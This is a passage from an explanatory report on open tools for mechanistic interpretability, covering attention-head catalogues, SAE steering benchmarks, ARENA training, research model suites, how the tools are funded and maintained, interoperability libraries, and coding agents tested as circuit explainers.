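Hanna and colleagues point out that because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph can show that information moved from one token to another but not why a head attended there. They add that the graph may miss important steps if much of the input comes from error nodes. In April 2026 Neuronpedia added graphs by the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University that include features for attention, though only for one small model, Qwen3-1.7B.

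### What a page about an attention head proves

Nanda's "wiki" of attention heads now exists in part. Lin and Chanin (June 2026) announced pages for more than 36,000 heads in 37 models in *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*. The pages use Anthropic's tool HeadVis, and visitors can rank a model's heads by four measures: induction, attention to the previous token, attention to the token itself, and how widely the head spreads its attention. These measures cover only some of the types of head that Nanda wanted the wiki to include. The matching request for neurons was not met until November 2026, when Neuronpedia, which began with the neurons of one small model, released data on 8.6 million neurons in nine models.

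*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), the paper that introduced the tool, also helps show how far to trust such pages. The team used the tool on Claude Haiku 3.5, one of Anthropic's own models. Their induction score is like Nanda's test for induction heads, but uses ordinary text instead of repeated random tokens. It detects only exact repeats, so it misses a head they found that performs induction on sounds. This head matches rhymes in poetry: at "gleam", it attends to the line break after "dream", which helps the model predict a new line.

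Earlier work at Anthropic had found that another head tracks the width of a line of text by attending from one line break to the previous one. Luger and colleagues looked at the head on a broad range of text and found that it also joins the pieces of long words and years that the tokenizer has split. For example, it attends from "ability" back to "interpret", and from "776" back to the "1" of 1776. The head's internal activations fell into three clusters, one for each behaviour, so the researchers were fairly confident that it has three unrelated functions.

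The examples suggested that the head handles every year from 1000 to 1999. But when the researchers swapped one year after another into the same sentence, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986. Neither the attention patterns nor an analysis of which features drove the attention had revealed this limit. The open version of HeadVis has no box for typing in new text, so users have to run this kind of test in a library such as TransformerLens.

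A third head attends to the odd one out, but this was hard to see in the examples. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities as "all cities in" some country, although one was in a different country. In 98% of cases, the head attended most from the country's name to the foreign city. But in one passage of ordinary text, it attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to a seemingly unrelated "a". The passage was about a trip to Zambia, and an earlier head had copied information about Zambia to the position of "a". When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention fell from 0.87 to 0.08. A display of tokens cannot show what earlier heads have written at each position, so a page of examples may look random even when the head is doing something systematic.

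### Are SAE features worth cataloguing?

If a label is right, strengthening the feature should make the model write about the concept it names. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AxBench* and found that SAEs did badly. They took 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B, from Neuronpedia's labels for Gemma Scope features. They then strengthened each concept's feature while the model followed ordinary instructions. A language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is zero if any of them is zero.

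They compared SAEs with several other methods. One was simply to ask for the concept in the prompt. Another, LoRA, fine-tunes a small set of added weights. The simplest method that acts on activations, difference in means, uses 72 texts with the concept and 72 without:

*w* = average activation with the concept − average activation without it

The researchers then added a multiple of *w* to the activations. They also tested how well most of the methods detect a concept in text. The detection score is the probability that a text with the concept ranks above one without it, so random guessing scores 0.5.

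| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA | 0.615 | not tested |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE, feature with the matching label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE, feature chosen using the labelled texts | 0.157 | 0.917 |

The last two rows suggest that poor labels explain much of the failure at detection, since a better-chosen feature nearly closes the gap. Poor labels don't explain the failure at steering, where choosing the feature this way didn't help. Wu and colleagues attributed the low scores partly to Neuronpedia's labels, which they said often describe single words and miss more abstract concepts.

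Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argued that many features detect something in the input but have little effect on the output. One feature in an early layer activates on the word "primary", but strengthening it a lot only made the model repeat "school". Strengthening a "hair" feature in a later layer produced a fluent sentence about a girl's hair. To find the features that do affect the output, they strengthened each feature once on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and checked whether the tokens it should promote became more likely. After they removed the features that failed this check, the steering score in layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B was 0.546, compared with 0.191 in AxBench and 0.602 for LoRA.

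The check produced only part of this gain. Arad and colleagues' SAEs scored 0.293 without it, so something else in their set-up also helped. In layer 31, the check raised the score from 0.387 to 0.470, compared with 0.140 in AxBench. The new averages also leave out every concept whose feature failed the check, whereas the AxBench figures for other methods cover all the concepts.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced the labels with tags that users had given to posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums, such as "baseball". They ran the posts through Gemma 2 9B, matched features to the tags, and kept up to 50 of the best matches per forum. With the "alcohol" feature turned up, the model correctly translated "good evening" into French and then advised the reader to drink responsibly. On several forums, steering with the matched features worked about as well as LoRA had in AxBench,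 but less well than prompting.

Jørgensen and Hansen describe AxBench as using one steering strength for all features, but AxBench reports choosing the strength separately for each concept, so this doesn't explain why the results differ. Jørgensen and Hansen's selection of features probably explains some of the difference, because the features they chose steered better than random ones even under their original Neuronpedia labels. Their method also failed to steer Llama 3.1 8B well, so it is unclear how far the result extends beyond Gemma.

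The two sides measured different things. AxBench sampled features from the catalogue and assumed their labels were correct, as a visitor to Neuronpedia might, while the replies chose features that were likely to work. Anyone who wants to steer with a feature they have looked up should therefore test its effect on the output first, though a prompt is the better choice if they only want the model to mention a topic. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering "controlled damage" to the model, and think it is more useful to researchers, as a causal test of whether a feature's label is right.

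## Have open tools made the research easier to enter, and who keeps them running?

Open tools have probably made it easier to start doing mechanistic interpretability. A beginner can repeat published experiments on pretrained models in a free online notebook. But the available numbers only measure how many people use the tools, so we can't tell how many would have entered the field without them. Some of the most popular tools depend on very few people and little money.

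### From tutorial to research problem

Nanda wrote guides for newcomers to the field that are built around TransformerLens. In *Concrete Steps to Get Started in Transformer Mechanistic Interpretability*, he advises them to spend at least a third of their time writing code and exploring models. After learning the basics of machine learning and transformers, they work through Callum McDougall's exercises on TransformerLens and induction heads until they understand about 80% of the solutions. They can then replicate a paper or choose a problem from the 2022 list, preferably one graded A or B. If they can't decide, they can try five problems for a day or two each and keep their favourite. Models up to the size of GPT-2 Medium run in a free notebook, where a simple experiment takes minutes. *Mechanistic Interpretability Quickstart Guide*, which Nanda wrote for a weekend hackathon, shortens the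 process to watching a video about transformers, skimming the TransformerLens demo, copying it into a notebook and picking a problem.

Jay Bailey put Nanda's problems into a shared spreadsheet so that people could sort them by difficulty, avoid duplicating work and find collaborators. A later online table of the problems has 339 rows. At least 12 rows have a note from someone working on the problem. One person wrote five of these notes, and the latest dates from April 2024. None of the notes is about the tooling problems, but people have since built several of the tools Nanda asked for, so the table is a poor record of how much work the list inspired.

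McDougall also founded ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, a five-week course in London. According to *How ARENA course material gets made*, one set of its exercises also introduces participants to TransformerLens, and another also introduces them to nnsight. In a more recent set, from *New ARENA material*, participants write their own code for attribution graphs and use circuit-tracer.

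ARENA received 571 applications for the course that ended in June 2026, up from about 370 for the previous one, and 26 people finished it. On average, they rated their skill in mechanistic interpretability at 3.7 out of 10 before the course and 6.4 after it, and their confidence in identifying circuits rose from 4.3 to 7.9. However, their ratings for reinforcement learning (3.0 to 6.0) and evaluating language models (3.7 to 7.3) rose more than their rating for mechanistic interpretability. Those two subjects don't depend on interpretability tools, so good teaching could explain the gains in all three. The participants also weren't typical beginners, since twelve had or were studying for a doctorate, and ARENA says it is not a true entry-level programme.

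Many people use the tools outside the course. In 2025 a commenter on the funding site Manifund counted more than 500 public code repositories that depend on TransformerLens, including some from Meta and Redwood Research. By April 2026 NDIF listed 32 papers that had used its service. But AI research grew quickly in these years, and no study seems to have separated the tools' effect from that growth. A study could count the papers about a model before and after TransformerLens added support for it, and compare the change with the change for similar models it didn't support.

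### Models made for research

Newcomers also need models to study, and Nanda warns in his guide that training a language model takes a lot of computing power. Suites of trained models let them study how size, chance and training affect a model without having to train one themselves.

Nanda's own suite consists of toy language models with one to four layers, so researchers can see what each extra layer makes possible. Nanda trained different versions of these models from the same initial weights, with the data in the same order. Many induction heads still formed in different places, but in the three-layer models, head 3 of layer 2 always became an induction head. This could be because the versions started from the same weights, but researchers can't tell from these models alone.

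Stanford researchers trained ten copies of GPT-2, five at each of two sizes, each from a different random seed. One of Nanda's grade A problems is to check whether these models contain the John-and-Mary circuit, and a beginner could do this by reusing Redwood's code almost unchanged. If the circuit appears in all five copies of one size, it is unlikely to be an accident of a single training run.

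Pythia, a set of models from the research group EleutherAI, lets researchers study how a model changes during training. The models range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and EleutherAI published 154 checkpoints of each, which are copies saved at different points in training. A researcher can run the test for induction heads on each copy to see when the heads form. Olmo 3, which the nonprofit lab Ai2 released in November 2025, serves the same purpose for more capable models. It comes with its training data and with checkpoints from the later stages that teach it to follow instructions and reason. Its smallest model has 7 billion parameters, so starting with Pythia's smaller models still takes less computing power.

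### Why so many papers study weak models

Even with these tools, many researchers have kept studying models much less capable than the best available. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues surveyed 184 interpretability papers and noted the largest open-weight model in each. In 60.6% of the papers published since February 2023, that model scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge on which guessing scores 25%. Better open models existed by then, so Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues suggested that engineering barriers may be part of the reason researchers hadn't used them. A model with 530 billion parameters, for example, needs about a terabyte of processor memory, so a researcher has to split it across several machines and adapt the experiment to that setup.

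Researchers may also prefer small models. Nanda's guide describes models too big for one processor as a "massive pain" to run, but adds that small ones allow faster experiments and still contain plenty to discover. Someone testing a new method may choose GPT-2 Small, even with free access to a larger model, because it contains circuits that researchers already understand. The survey recorded which models people used but not why, so it can't show how much each reason matters. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues also had a reason to favor the engineering explanation, since they were presenting nnsight and NDIF as the remedy.

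The review that supplied the papers was published in 2024, too early to show whether that remedy has worked. No one seems to have repeated the survey since. The 40% threshold would also be less informative now, because Google's Gemma 2 2B, released in July 2024, scores about 50% on MMLU with 2 billion parameters. The share of papers below the threshold could fall a lot without anyone moving to large models.

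### Private tools and open ones

The biggest experiments still happen inside companies. In *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, the interpretability company Goodfire describes how it studied Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters. To train a sparse autoencoder on the model, Goodfire wanted one layer's activations on 3 billion tokens. Collecting them at 100 tokens per second would have taken about a year.

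Goodfire instead modified SGLang, an open serving program like vLLM. Such programs are fast partly because they merge text from different requests into one batch and cut long texts into pieces, so the activations come out mixed together. Goodfire's version copies the activations to a spare area of the processor's memory so the model can keep running. In the background, it moves the copies to ordinary memory, works out which text and position each one belongs to, and writes them to disk. The modified program handled 14,000 tokens per second on a machine with eight processors. With ten such machines, the job takes about six hours, and the compressed activations fill about 33 terabytes. Goodfire then used the autoencoder's features to steer the model's reasoning as it was being generated.

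Open tools have improved access to software more than access to hardware. Anyone can download Kimi K2 Thinking and SGLang, but few academic groups have 80 high-end processors available for a night. Interp-engine and vLLM-Lens provide fast software, while NDIF also provides the hardware.

AI companies also release more of their internal tools than in 2021, when Anthropic did not release Garcon, but they don't always support them. Luger and colleagues' public code for HeadVis includes the display but leaves out key functions that run a model and compute the data to show. It instead provides detailed descriptions of what each function must produce. Users are supposed to give these to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to implement. Anthropic does not maintain the code or accept contributions. Most people will find it easier to use the version on Neuronpedia.

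### Who maintains the tools, and who pays

Maintenance of TransformerLens passed from Nanda to Bryce Meyer and then, in February 2026, to Jonah Larson. Larson had spent a decade developing business software and learned about the library from Meyer, a former colleague. He started contributing in autumn 2025 and took over when Meyer needed to step back. The handover worked, in that version 3.0 came out in April, but it relied on Meyer knowing someone with the skills and time to take it on.

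In 2025 Meyer asked for $13,000 on Manifund to build the new version: $10,000 for two months of his own work and $3,000 for a contributor he was mentoring. A total of $30,000 would have funded his work for the rest of the year. Nanda, who had suggested that he apply, paid for two months and disclosed that some of his own projects would benefit. Meyer later reported that he had enough funding to work full-time until the end of 2025.

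McDougall commented on the appeal that TransformerLens had been "invaluable to the creation of ARENA". Open Philanthropy's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* (2025) announced a grant of £817,200 (about $1 million) for the course, more than 30 times what Meyer was hoping to raise. A course costs more than one programmer because it has to pay for teachers and housing, but the comparison suggests that a modest grant could do much to secure a library that hundreds of projects use.

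NDIF has the largest public funding of these projects, a $9 million grant from the US National Science Foundation to Northeastern University. Neuronpedia and SAELens share a donation page, Neuronpedia's *Decode*. The donor listed there is David Chanin, who works on SAELens. The page probably doesn't show all their income. If the money ran out, others could take over much of the work, because Neuronpedia's code is open and more than 4 terabytes of its data can be downloaded.

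### Getting the tools to work together

A researcher might record activations with nnsight, analyse them with SAELens and test the result with code from a recent paper. These tools may use different names for the same part of the model and save their results in different formats. Two projects from 2026 try to fix these mismatches.

*MURANO* (Makou, Böge and colleagues, 2026) divides an experiment into steps that share one store of results. Each step lists its inputs and outputs, so the software can report a missing input before running the step. MURANO also gives parts of a model standard addresses, such as "L5.self_attn.h3" for head 3 in layer 5. Testing every attention head on the John-and-Mary task takes 17 statements of code with MURANO and 35 with nnsight alone. An experiment with SAE features takes 13, compared with 24 using SAELens directly. Makou and colleagues caution that these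 counts leave out imports and shared set-up, and that they did not test whether people work faster or make fewer mistakes.

Makou and colleagues' rerun of the John-and-Mary study also shows why easier experiments still need careful interpretation. Patching the three main name movers reduced the logit difference more than patching any other heads. But when they ablated all three, the difference hardly changed, from 3.484 to 3.520. Someone who ran only the ablation might conclude that the heads don't matter, when backup heads may have taken over.

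Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, concentrate on finding circuits automatically. Their library, CircuitKIT, brings together 13 methods that researchers had mostly published as separate code. Several of them avoid patching every connection in the model one at a time by estimating all the effects together:

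score of a connection = (clean activation − corrupted activation) · gradient

The gradient is the rate at which the logit difference changes as the receiving part's input changes slightly. If the activation is a single number that falls by 2 on the corrupted prompt, and the gradient is 0.3, the estimated drop in the logit difference is 0.6. This estimate is quick to compute, but it assumes the effect is linear, so it can be wrong when a large change has a different effect per unit than a small one.

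A common library matters because published scores are hard to compare. Researchers judge a circuit by ablating everything outside it and checking whether the model can still do the task, but changing the type of ablation can reverse the ranking of methods. CircuitKIT runs the same set of checks on circuits from any of its 13 methods. Only six of those methods have been tested on several model families, and the other seven have been tested only on GPT-2 with the John-and-Mary task.

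MURANO and CircuitKIT don't yet form a common standard. MURANO runs on nnsight, CircuitKIT runs on version 2 of TransformerLens, and each has its own format for results. CircuitKIT's code is public, but its licence isn't open source in the usual sense.

### Coding agents as toolmakers and researchers

Coding agents could reduce the work of maintaining these tools. Larson is developing a tool that has Claude draft the adapter for a new model architecture, given only the architecture's name on Hugging Face. Contributors would then correct and test the draft. Anthropic relies on agents even more with the incomplete HeadVis code, since it assumes that each user's agent can write the missing parts.

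Agents can also run the experiments. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, June 2026) tested them on 84 small circuits whose workings were already known. To make the circuits, researchers had converted short programs into transformers and then retrained the transformers to look more like ordinary ones. One program computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "x", so for the input "c", "x", "a" it outputs 0, 1/2 and 1/3. In the resulting model, an MLP detects each "x" and an attention head in the next layer computes the fraction.

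The agent receives the circuit's location and a few examples of inputs and outputs, and must work out what each part does. It uses TransformerLens to look at a part's activations, proposes an explanation and designs a test. For the MLP above, it might swap activations between an "x" and another token and check whether the fraction changes as if the tokens had been swapped. If the test refutes the explanation, the agent tries again, up to three times. Finally, it gives each part one of five labels, describes the part in words and explains what the whole circuit does.

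| Model running the agent | Correct labels | Quality of descriptions (0 to 1) | Correct account of the task | Code that ran without errors | Soundness of planned tests (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% | 1.71 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% | 1.24 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% | 1.41 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% | 0.71 |

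The labels are the easiest to get right. The most common label applies to 72 of the 163 parts, so an agent that always chose it would be right 44% of the time. The descriptions are harder, and even the best models scored below 0.6 on them. GPT-5.4 planned the best tests, but almost half of its attempts to run code failed. Common mistakes included mixing up the dimensions of arrays and misusing TransformerLens functions. Simpler tools might prevent these mistakes, and newer models will probably make fewer of them.

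Khan and colleagues then tried the agent on a circuit in Llama-3-8B that adds three numbers. Human judges rated 8 of Claude's 10 descriptions as correct and the other 2 as partly correct. GPT-5.4 got 6 right and 3 partly right. Gemini, which had given the best descriptions on the small circuits, got 1 right and 7 wrong. It often described a part as causing the answer because the part's activations were related to the answer, a mistake that ablation or patching is supposed to catch.

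For 31 of the small circuits, the researchers also gave Claude Code the same information but let it choose its own procedure. It identified the task about 77% of the time, as often as the structured agent did. However, it tested its explanation by changing the model's activations in only 15 cases. In 12 it relied on observation alone, and in 4 it worked out the task from the examples without loading the model. A newcomer who hands an experiment to an agent may get a correct description of what a model does with no evidence of how the model does it.
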